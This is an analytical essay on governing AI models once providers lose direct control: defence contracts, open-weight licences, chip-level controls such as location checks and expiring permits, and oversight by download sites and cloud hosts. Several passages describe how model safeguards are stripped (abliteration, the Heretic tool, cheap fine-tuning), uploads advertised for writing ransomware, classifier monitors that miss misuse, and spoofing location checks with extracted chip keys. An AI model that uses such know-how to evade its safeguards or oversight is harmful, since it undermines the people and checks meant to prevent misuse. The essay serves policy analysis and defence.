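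OpenAI argued that its limits were more enforceable than Anthropic's because of how it would host the model. The model runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI runs the safety system and can update its classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI does not install the model on "edge" devices such as drones, and it says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on such devices. OpenAI could end the contract if the Department broke the terms.

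| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Government systems and partners' platforms | Cloud only |
| Provider's view of use | None directly | Through its safety system and cleared staff |
| Can the provider block a request? | Only through refusals trained into the model | Yes, with classifiers it can update |
| Legal basis of the limits | Bans that apply even to lawful uses | Mostly existing law and policy |
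| Remedy for a breach | End the contract or withhold new versions | Block requests or end the contract |

OpenAI is right that hosting the model helps, because it gives the company at least a chance to notice a violation and stop it. Anthropic had no way to check whether the Department was obeying its terms. Critics doubt that OpenAI's safety system can catch and stop violations reliably. Amodei dismissed the system as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was not a neutral judge, having just lost the contract to OpenAI, but there are good reasons for doubt.

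A classifier would need facts that may not be in the prompt. A request to match a list of phone numbers to locations looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans. A request to rank targets does not show whether an officer will review the ranking before anyone fires. Cleared staff could ask, but only about work they know about. Keeping the model off drones helps less than OpenAI suggests, because a model in the cloud could choose targets and send them to a weapon that runs simpler software.

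The wording is also weaker than the three prohibitions suggest. The published contract forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and the Department writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But the published text gives a date only for a directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing them, so a court might not read the other references as limited to today's versions.

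The first version relied on existing law to limit surveillance, though Amodei had just explained why existing law was not enough. On 2 March OpenAI and the Department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. These changes improved the agreement, but the new terms still cover only intentional surveillance, so they may not prevent the government from collecting Americans' data as a by-product of spying on foreigners.

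The Department excluded a company that could not interfere with a deployed model and signed with one that can block requests during an operation. This is hard to reconcile with its stated fear that Anthropic would disable Claude during a war. The Department seems to have cared more about who had the final say under the contract. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety system, but the published terms don't cover what happens if that system blocks a lawful use. The Department could then complain that OpenAI has the veto it refused to give Anthropic.

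### Licences on open weights

A government can download open weights without negotiating with anyone, but it still receives them under a licence. Three releases from 2025 cover most of the range of licences. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the shorter MIT licence with one added condition, and Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4.

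| | Llama 4 (Meta, American) | gpt-oss (OpenAI, American) | Kimi K2 (Moonshot, Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Many, including military uses, espionage and running critical infrastructure | None in the licence; a short usage policy requires users to obey the law | None |
| Size threshold | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | None | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
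| Termination | Meta can end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model | Patent rights end for anyone who sues over patents in the model | No termination clause |

Llama's terms would exclude many of the customers who most want to host a model. Armies can't use Llama without separate permission from Meta, which gave it to American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Meta's policy also denies companies based in the European Union the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, although customers may use products built on those models.

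Terms can change from one version to the next, so buyers need to read the licence for the exact model they plan to run. DeepSeek banned military use in the original licence for its V3 model in December 2024. A month later it released R1 under the plain MIT licence, which has no such ban.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache suit customers who want continued access to a model and control over how they use it, because the developer keeps almost no legal control over their copy. But these licences don't require the developer to fix flaws, warn users about new jailbreaks or pay for damage, as a buyer would expect of a supplier. They also don't require users to keep logs, report a theft or leave the model's safeguards in place.

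#### Enforcement

No court seems to have enforced a use restriction on open weights. The best-known apparent breach came to light in 2024, when Chinese researchers, some at a People's Liberation Army institute, described a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta told Reuters that the use was unauthorised and against its policy. It does not appear to have sued, and a lawsuit would have had little chance of making a Chinese military institute delete its copy of the model.

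Meta knew about the tool only because its makers published a paper. A user who didn't publicise their work could break the same rule for years without any outsider noticing.

A developer that sued might also find its licence hard to enforce. Open-source licences rest mainly on copyright, and American copyright protects human authorship. It is unsettled whether that protection covers model weights, which are produced by a training program. If it doesn't, the licence might still bind people as a contract, but only those who accepted it. Someone who got the weights from a friend may never have accepted it.

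Use restrictions can still influence companies with lawyers, auditors and a reputation to lose. A bank, for example, will probably read Llama's usage policy and follow it. The restrictions do little to stop criminals and hostile armies, who are the main reason for having them.

### Terms for a customer that hosts its own model

A provider that licenses weights to one customer knows who that customer is, so it can ask for much more than providers ask for in public licences. For example, a health ministry might want its own copy of a leading model to work on patient records. The provider would want to know about serious misuse but would have no right to see the records.

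The contract could require the ministry to log every prompt on its own machines and let an independent auditor inspect a sample once a year. The auditor would tell the provider only whether the ministry had kept to the terms. Claude Gov's risk scores would suit this arrangement, because they already stay with the government and an auditor could start with the highest ones. But the ministry could run a second copy of the model that the auditor never sees.

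Reporting incidents is less of a burden on the customer. The ministry could promise to tell the provider within, say, three days if someone steals the weights, gets past the safeguards or uses the model in a serious crime. It could describe a new jailbreak without sharing any patient's data, and the provider could then fix the flaw for everyone else. The ministry and the provider could base the contract's security duties on Google's terms for its air-gapped Gemini.

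A contract with a ministry in the EU whose system counts as high-risk would mostly extend the monitoring and logging duties that the ministry already has under the AI Act. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a contract covering such a system would have to create the duties itself.

#### Escrow and notice

The ministry also wants promises from the provider. In ordinary software contracts, a neutral company often holds the source code in escrow and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. A provider could deposit a model's weights and the software that runs them in the same way. Fifty customers could then share one well-guarded copy instead of each holding their own, which would greatly reduce the chance of theft in normal times. But the escrow company would become an attractive target, and each customer would need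 enough chips ready to run the model on the day it arrived.

Escrow protects better against a provider's bankruptcy than against an order like the one in June. That order covered transfers within a foreign country, so an escrow company in Paris would have needed an American licence to hand the weights to a French ministry. The French company might hand them over without one, but an American provider could hardly sign a contract that required this.

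A promise not to suspend service without notice has a similar gap. The provider could reasonably agree to give 30 days' notice and written reasons before cutting off a whole organisation, while keeping the right to block a single stolen key immediately. But it can't promise to disobey its own government, so the contract would need an exception for legal orders, which would have covered the June shutdown.

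Such promises also have to be believable. Despite Amodei's offer of a smooth transition, Michael argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off. His argument was undone by evidence that Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. A customer that fears a shutdown should therefore ask for a copy that the provider can't reach, and use the notice clause to avoid unexpected disruption to services that the provider still runs.

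### When the customer is a state

A company that breaks these terms risks an expensive lawsuit. A state can limit the lawsuit or prevent the provider from proving its case.

A copyright owner generally can't get a court order to stop the US government from using its work. Section 1498 of the federal judicial code limits the owner to suing for money, so a provider that objected to the use of its model for mass surveillance might eventually receive compensation while the surveillance continued. Secrecy can prevent even compensation. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets stop a court from deciding a contract claim of this kind, it should grant neither side relief. A dispute about how a classified programme chooses its targets could easily end the same way.

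Foreign states have immunity in American courts, with an exception for commercial activity, which normally includes buying software. A provider might therefore win damages from a foreign defence ministry. But American law protects a foreign state's military property from seizure, so the provider could not have the ministry's servers taken away.

| Term | Against a company | Against a state that claims secrecy |
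|---|---|---|
| Local logs | Useful if an auditor or court can demand them | The state classifies them |
| Audits | The provider can sue if the customer refuses | Only cleared officials may look |
| Incident reports | Fairly good for theft, which the customer also wants to stop | Good for jailbreaks, poor for uses the state approved |
| Security duties | Outside inspectors can check them | The state's own inspectors check them |
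| Escrow of weights | Works after a bankruptcy | A government may forbid the release |
| Notice before suspension | The customer can claim damages | The provider's own government can override it |

Oversight bodies within the state could fill part of the gap. An inspector general or a parliamentary committee with security clearances could read the logs and confirm to the provider each year, without revealing any secrets, that nobody had used the model for a forbidden purpose. This depends on the overseer's independence, which a software contract can't guarantee. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

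The provider's best remedy is probably to withhold the next version, which requires neither a court nor access to secret logs. The threat has force if the customer wants to stay close to the frontier, as the D.C. Circuit's remark about amber suggests. But withholding works slowly, because the old copy keeps running, and it works only if no other provider offers the customer a better model with fewer conditions. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Department had many other vendors. He had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to keep supplying Claude without its two bans.

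## Controls built into chips

Even a state that can classify its logs and ignore a licence needs accelerators to run a large model. Very few companies design and make the best accelerators, so researchers and legislators have looked for ways to build into the chips some of the control that a provider loses when it hands over the weights. A chip could report its location, stop working when a permit runs out, or enforce rules that several parties have agreed on.

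### What a chip can check

An accelerator does arithmetic on large tables of numbers. Software converts a prompt into numbers before it reaches the chip, which does the same kinds of multiplication whether the request is to repair a program or attack one. Even a chip that could read the text would do no better than the classifiers providers already run, which have trouble distinguishing a thief from a hired penetration tester.

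Chips are much better at checks that have a definite answer. A chip can verify a signature, check whether a permit has expired, or count the operations it has performed. It can prove its identity to a distant server, and the time its reply takes sets a limit on how far it can be from that server. It can also sign a report on the software it is running, as an enclave does.

In principle, a chip could block any model that runs without an approved classifier. But the chip would have to identify the model first, and fine-tuning changes the hash used to identify it. If the chip ran only models with known hashes, a ministry couldn't use a model it had fine-tuned on its own archives. Allowing unknown hashes would also let people run models that had been fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests.

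Chip controls are therefore a poor replacement for a provider's ability to screen requests or link them over time. They can mainly replace its ability to revoke access, once someone has discovered the misuse by other means.

### Location verification

A location check works roughly like this:

1. A "landmark" server, whose position the inspector knows, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends it back.
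3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The inspector repeats this with other servers and compares the result with the address where the chip should be.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

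The estimate is rough because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

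Nvidia, which makes most of the leading accelerators, already has a tool for verifying chip locations, called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. It was initially optional, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and supplies records for US government audits. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, but location verification is much closer to general use than the other chip controls.

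Location verification has serious weaknesses. Someone who extracted a chip's private key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with server processors, could leave a cheap computer in the approved building to respond to location checks in place of a chip in another country. An air-gapped chip can't respond at all, so an inspector would have to visit to tell whether it was on a ministry's secure network or in a smuggler's warehouse.

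A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia without moving them, and a criminal can misuse a model on chips that are still in the building named on the export licence.

A defence ministry may not want a foreign company to know where its computers are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes software that also monitors power use and temperature, which could show when a military site is unusually busy. Nvidia's new requirement doesn't cover ministries that own their chips, but American law might soon cover them.

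### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of American AI chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters use security mechanisms for advanced AI chips. These could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office expects the work to require ten more government employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten people can't visit many data centres, so exporters and their customers would have to do most of the checking.

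An early version of the Chip Security Act would have treated self-hosting customers worse than American cloud companies. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed audits, pings from a landmark server, or periodic certificates from a company headquartered in the United States. To issue a certificate, the company or its subsidiaries had to continuously control the chips and operate them. An American cloud company could have certified its own data centre in Paris, but a French ministry running its own machines would have had to admit auditors, answer pings or persuade the Commerce Department to accept another method.

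The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing. But Nvidia imposed its own tracking requirement less than three weeks later, which makes Foster's account easy to believe.

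On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The plan would also attach the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

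The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Nvidia lobbied to have a similar measure removed from last year's bill and succeeded, but it now supports limits on exports to China and says it trusts Congress to set them. The Act would help the government find chips, but the requirements that the Budget Office and Faisal describe do not include a way to switch the chips off.

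### Offline licensing

A chip with an offline licence works only while it holds a valid permit, which it can check without a network connection. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests such licences for military and industrial sites that can't stay online. One way to build them would be as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number, the licensor's public key and a counter that can only go up.
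2. The licensor signs a permit that names the chip and sets an allowance, such as 30 days of use or a fixed amount of computation.
3. The customer loads the permit over a network or from a memory stick.
4. The chip checks the signature and its own number. It also checks that the permit is newer than the last one, so that nobody can reuse an old permit.
5. The chip counts down the allowance. If no new permit arrives in time, it slows down or stops.

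This would suit an air-gapped ministry much better than Google's connected version of Gemini, which shuts down after half an hour without a signal. Permits can arrive by courier, and no prompts have to leave the building.

To enforce a permit that expires, a disconnected chip needs a clock that its owner can't stop or turn back. A permit that limits computation instead of time wouldn't need the clock, but it would last a light user much longer than a heavy one. Gomes points to Keyfort, a research system that adds reliable timekeeping and protection against restoring old data with about 750 extra lines of trusted code. Keyfort works with small enclaves on a processor, so it is far from a licensing system for a rack of accelerators. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches, so they presumably don't require permits like these.

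Licensing has other weaknesses. A customer that can read the weights can copy them to chips that need no permit. Someone who steals the licensor's signing key can issue permits to anyone. An expired permit stops everything on the chip, so a hospital that lost its permit because of an employee's misuse might also lose the system that reads its scans.

#### How long a permit should last

Suppose a permit lasts T days and customers' renewals are evenly spread. When the licensor decides to refuse a customer's next renewal, the current permit has between zero and T days left, so the customer can continue for T/2 days on average. During that time, a misuser can keep causing harm, while a customer refused by mistake can look for a substitute or try to get the decision reversed.

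The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. The table also shows what would happen if a licensor refused every renewal for that long and then resumed immediately.

| Permit length | Average time until a refused customer stops | Renewals a year | Customers stopped during an 18-day refusal | Average days lost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Half a day | 365 | 100% | 17.5 |
| 30 days | 15 days | About 12 | 60% | 5.4 |
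| 180 days | 90 days | About 2 | 10% | 0.9 |

Even a one-day permit is too slow to stop a break-in that takes three hours. But if a campaign lasted a month, like the French-speaking hacktivist's, and the licensor learned of it on the first day, a one-day permit would prevent nearly all the rest. A 30-day permit would prevent half of the campaign on average, and a 180-day permit less than a tenth.

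One-day permits are hardly practical for an air-gapped site, since somebody would have to deliver one every day. With one-day permits, the June order would also have shut down every customer's machines almost immediately. With 180-day permits, nine customers in ten would not have noticed the order, but a malicious customer would typically keep working for three months after the licensor discovered the misuse.

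A customer could protect itself by renewing early. If it replaces each 30-day permit after 15 days, it always has at least 15 days left, but so does a misuser who renews on the same schedule.

Fifteen days may be enough to switch to another company's API, but buying accelerators can take months. A customer that is refused and must run its own model could therefore be unable to replace its chips in time, even with a 180-day permit. Gomes's suggestion of restricting a chip that misses a check-in, rather than shutting it down at once, would help. A ministry could keep its most important work going at a lower speed while it appealed. However, the restriction would also leave a misuser with a slower machine instead of none.

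### Nvidia, China and kill switches

Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them to get into the chip. It added that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). That December, it said its location software had no kill switch either.

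The objection is strong against a secret command that could stop chips remotely, because anyone who discovered the command could disable hospitals and power companies around the world. The objection is weaker against a permit system that buyers know about and outsiders can inspect. Someone who stole the signing key could issue permits but couldn't cancel those already in the chips. To stop a customer, an attacker would have to block its renewals until the current permit ran out.

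Nvidia still has a point, because a mistake in the code that checks permits could affect every chip of the same model. The service that issues renewals would also be an obvious target in a war. Longer permits would give the licensor more time to recover from an attack, which is another reason not to limit them to a day.

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. There seems to be no public evidence that the H20 contains a back door. When senators moved to put the three chip bills into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

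China has an interest in discrediting a law meant to keep chips away from it, but a buyer in an allied country faces the same practical difficulty. A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and a ministry can't inspect them all for a hidden function. It has to trust Nvidia's statement and trust that the US government won't later require Nvidia to add a control through a software update, although an air-gapped customer could refuse the update.

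### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A location check or a permit does one fixed job. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would let people change what a chip enforces after it leaves the factory. Petrie and colleagues proposed the design in 2025. According to Gomes's summary, it adds a secure "guarantee processor" and a tamper-proof enclosure to the AI chip.

The parties first choose a set of rules and decide who may change them. This could be the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states. The guarantee processor checks the chip's work against the rules, and can block work that breaks them or sign a statement about work that complies. By combining statements from many chips, an inspector could confirm, for example, that a company had used less than a certain amount of computation to train a model, without learning anything else about the model.

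FlexHEG could, in theory, let a provider and a ministry enforce a rule that the provider's model runs only with a particular classifier, and require both their signatures to change that rule. This would prevent the ministry from removing the classifier and the provider from later making it stricter without the ministry's consent, protections that neither gets from an ordinary contract.

The design is far from ready. The full version needs new chips, although some existing hardware might support parts of it. Its proponents want the enclosure to resist tampering even by states, and attacks on today's enclaves show that current hardware falls far short of that standard. Petrie and colleagues also expect that designers of early versions may have to choose between strong security and sophisticated rules. This constrains efforts to prevent misuse, because rules that depend more on what a model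 is doing require the guarantee processor to run more software, which is likely to contain more flaws.

Gomes thinks that adoption limits hardware controls more than technical feasibility does, because nearly everything depends on Nvidia, which designs the leading chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. That is probably true of location checks, but it seems too optimistic for FlexHEG until somebody has built an enclosure that skilled attackers can't open.

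### Supervised access for poorer countries

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants to use such chips to widen access to AI. Most countries can't train a leading model. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the necessary chips, and the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. For countries that can't train their own, open weights are one of the few ways to get a model they can adapt and run themselves.

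If richer countries restrict those weights without offering an alternative, Gomes argues, users will turn to smuggled chips, foreign APIs and tools their employers have banned. Supervision would then get worse. Gomes would prefer to let the weights circulate and put the supervision into the hardware, starting with three rules:

- Chips keep a signed record of any training run above a set amount of computation.
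- The most capable models run only as registered copies on approved hardware.
- Chips check in periodically, and those that don't lose some of their abilities.

An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system. Regional authorities under organisations such as the African Union or Mercosur would do the checking, so that poorer countries would help run the system as well as be subject to it.

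The evidence that restrictions drive people elsewhere is mixed. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned public AI tools. But these examples involve controls on chips and employers' rules, so they don't show what people would do if open weights became harder to get.

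There is better evidence that buyers would accept verification in return for chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, worried about the extra work but said the company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped it get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

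More importantly, Gomes's rules would miss most misuse. Gomes says removing a model's safeguards is the central danger of open weights, and cites an experiment that removed them with ten examples for less than 20 cents. A training run that small would fall below any sensible reporting threshold. Once the safeguards were gone, the model could write ransomware on an approved chip that had passed every check-in. Limiting a model to registered copies is also hard to combine with open weights, because anyone who has downloaded the file can run it on a chip that doesn't enforce the rule.

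#### Chips already sold

Gomes accepts that older chips will keep running outside the system for years, but argues that controls are worthwhile even if they cover only new production. The Montreal Protocol took this approach when it phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The share of uncontrolled chips could fall quickly. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had controls, uncontrolled chips would provide at most an eighth of the total after three years. But the comparison with the ozone layer is misleading for misuse, because each tonne of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories didn't make reduced the damage a little, whereas an attacker needs only one working machine. At $30,000 each, the $160 million of chips that this one smuggling network moved would amount to about 5,300 accelerators, enough for roughly 80 installations of Kimi K3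 at 64 accelerators per copy.

#### Chips made elsewhere

Controls on American chips also depend on buyers having no good alternative. Huawei and other Chinese companies already make AI accelerators, and China is very unlikely to let a foreign body control them. A country that disliked the terms attached to Nvidia's chips could buy Chinese ones instead, if they were good enough and available.

Stricter controls would lead more customers to consider avoiding controlled chips. Gomes cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off switch could deter even allied countries from using them. A location check probably wouldn't deter most commercial buyers, but a 30-day permit from Washington might, especially after June.

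#### Small models on ordinary machines

Data-centre controls don't affect a model that runs on a laptop. Gomes uses the Qwen3.5 family, which Alibaba released in February 2026, to show how easily people can now run smaller open models. The family comes in compressed versions for home computers, and free programs such as Ollama make installation simple.

Such models are much weaker than Kimi K3, but some misuse doesn't need a strong model. A romance scam mostly needs fluent, patient conversation. Small models also keep improving. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Tasks that require a rack of controlled accelerators today may therefore be possible on an ordinary computer in a few years.

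Putting permits into every laptop would close this gap, but it would also let governments switch off ordinary people's computers. Gomes takes that danger seriously even for data-centre chips. A government could use such controls to monitor research, hurt a company's competitors or deny computing power to its political opponents.

Given these tests, chip controls have a narrower use. They could make it harder to train or run the largest models in secret, and could help a supplier keep track of a known customer's machines. They would do little to supervise the many people who use smaller open models, in poorer countries or anywhere else.

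### Permits that need several states' keys

To prevent abuse, Gomes wants no single government, company or regulator to control the enforcement system. Independent auditors could read a record of every permit and refusal, and the rules would lapse unless the participants renewed them. Any decision to restrict chips would need signatures from several parties. Gomes takes the signature requirement from earlier researchers, who compare it to the locks on American nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to agree.

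Comparing chip permits to controls on nuclear weapons can lead to a bad design. Everyone wants a nuclear weapon to stay unused by default, so requiring more signatures makes it safer. But a chip with an expiring permit stops working unless the permit is renewed, so if renewal needs every state's signature, any one state can shut the customer down by doing nothing.

If five states hold keys and a permit needs k of their signatures, a customer loses the use of its chips when at least 6 − k states refuse to sign.

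| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop a customer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Any state can cut off any customer |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | A majority decides |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | One friendly state can keep a misuser running |

The middle option is the most sensible. If the United States had held one of five keys in June 2026, and other G7 members the rest, it would have needed two of them to agree before it could stop customers' chips. They seem unlikely to have agreed, since G7 leaders spent that month trying to regain access to American models.

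Which states hold keys matters as much as the number of signatures. Five close allies might all give in to pressure from Washington, and a country outside the group would gain little from answering to five foreign governments instead of one. Brazil would presumably want a key for itself or a Latin American partner. China would want one too, but Congress would almost certainly refuse while it is writing laws to keep the chips out of China.

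Shared keys also cover only the permit, while the chip's maker still writes the code that checks the signatures. The United States could order an American maker to change that code. A customer could refuse the update for chips it already has, but it couldn't stop the United States from blocking new chips, spare parts or technical support. A shared permit for chips would not have helped Anthropic's API customers in June, because the order cut off access to the model and didn't affect hardware.

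Giving keys to several states would therefore reduce the danger of a sudden cut-off, but chip users would still depend on the key holders. A ministry that worries about cut-offs will prefer chips that need no permit, which Nvidia still sells. The ministry might accept the permit if a provider agreed to license its best weights only for chips that had one.

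## Checks by model hosts, cloud operators and states

No provider monitors someone who runs an open-weight model on chips that need no permit, but other parties can still act as checks. The user usually gets the weights from a download site, and has to rent accelerators to run a large model unless they can afford to buy dozens. Employers can monitor how their staff use a model. An attack also has to get past the victim's defences, and anyone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs a source of DNA.

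| Who could act | What they can see | What they can stop | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | Files, their descriptions and the accounts that download them | New downloads from that site | Existing copies, and weights that a provider delivers privately |
| Company that serves open models through its own API | Prompts and answers | Single requests or whole accounts | Anyone who runs the model elsewhere |
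| Company that rents out machines | Customer's identity, payments and amount of computing | The whole rental | Customers with their own machines |
| Organisation that deploys a model | Its staff's prompts, if it keeps logs | Any use by its staff | Misuse that its leaders approve |
| Software makers and victims | Flaws and signs of an attack | Attacks through flaws they have fixed | Scams and stolen passwords |
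| DNA suppliers | The sequence and the buyer | The order | All non-biological misuse, and laboratories that make their own DNA |

### Download sites and the Hugging Face case

Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open weights, can see who uploads a model and how they describe it. It can't see how people use the model after downloading it, and evidence about how they use models stripped of their safeguards is mostly anecdotal, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

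In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged with terms such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). All three terms mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration does this by disabling a small part of the model that determines whether it refuses a request. Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered this part in 2024. A tool called Heretic now removes the safeguards from mainstream models.

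Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. But in November the site still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator. That model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests in the creator's own tests, and users can download it after accepting some conditions. A different uploader describes a GLM-5.3 model as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claims to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

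The policy depends on what a model's creator designed it for, and a download site has little evidence of that beyond the label. The two GLM-5.3 models from the same creator probably do much the same things, so an uploader may be able to stay within the rules by choosing a more neutral name. The site would learn more by running a few hundred harmful requests through each upload and counting how many the model answers. It could also measure the model's capabilities. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, so a stripped copy of it is much more worrying than one of a small chatbot.

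These tests would not separate an attacker's model from a defender's. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, says most demand for models stripped of their safeguards comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that these models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Arditi wants a middle way in which people can customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

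Removing stripped models from Hugging Face would not stop determined criminals, who can remove a model's safeguards themselves. Woodward points out that this still takes more effort than downloading a model already stripped, which seems right, but the effort is small and shrinking. A reasonable compromise would be for Hugging Face to check the identity of anyone who downloads the most capable stripped models. This would barely inconvenience a security company, but it would not affect copies on other sites or on people's disks.

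Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face means that the company that sells most of the accelerators for running open models will also decide which of those models the main download site carries. Nvidia has little commercial reason to be strict, but a government that wanted stricter rules would have to persuade only one company.

### Companies that rent out computing power

A hosting company that offers an open model through its own API sees every prompt, so it could do nearly everything that a provider does, but it may not want to. Abliteration.ai sells access to uncensored versions of models such as GLM-5.3 for offensive cyber operations and red-teaming (attacking a system to test it). SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers get a moderation layer for setting up their own guardrails. Criminal customers will leave these guardrails off, though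 the co-founder may be right that defenders need to move as fast as possible.

Companies that rent out bare machines know much less. They see who is paying, how many accelerators the customer uses and how much data goes in and out. They don't normally look at what the software is doing, and many customers chose them for that reason. The confidential mode on recent Nvidia chips can prevent the rental company from looking even if it wants to, whether the customer is a bank or a criminal.

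A cloud company can still check identities and end a rental, and it could reasonably check its largest customers more carefully. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour for each accelerator, renting the 64 that Kimi K3 needs would cost about $4,600 a day. Relatively few people spend that much, and a stolen credit card would not cover it for long. But someone who runs a smaller model on one machine for an evening is hard to tell apart from thousands of students and programmers.

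Cloud companies can also act on complaints. If a victim traces an attack to a rented machine, the company that owns the machine can switch it off within minutes. But an attacker can run the model on one company's machine and send the attack from another's, and then the complaint will reach only the second company.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those that trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. The rule never took effect, and President Trump later revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The rule would have missed most misuse of self-hosted models, because someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to train one.

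Governments could also make cloud companies liable for harm done with the open models they host. This would give the companies a reason to drop models like Kimi K3 altogether, but less reason to look for the few customers who misuse them. A duty to check customers' identities and answer complaints would target misuse much better.

### Organisations that deploy models

A ministry or firm that runs its own model can see far more of how it is used than any outsider can. It can log each prompt, link it to a named employee and ask what the employee was doing, but many organizations don't. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that companies are turning to open-weight models for cost, privacy and control, but that many are not addressing the risks.

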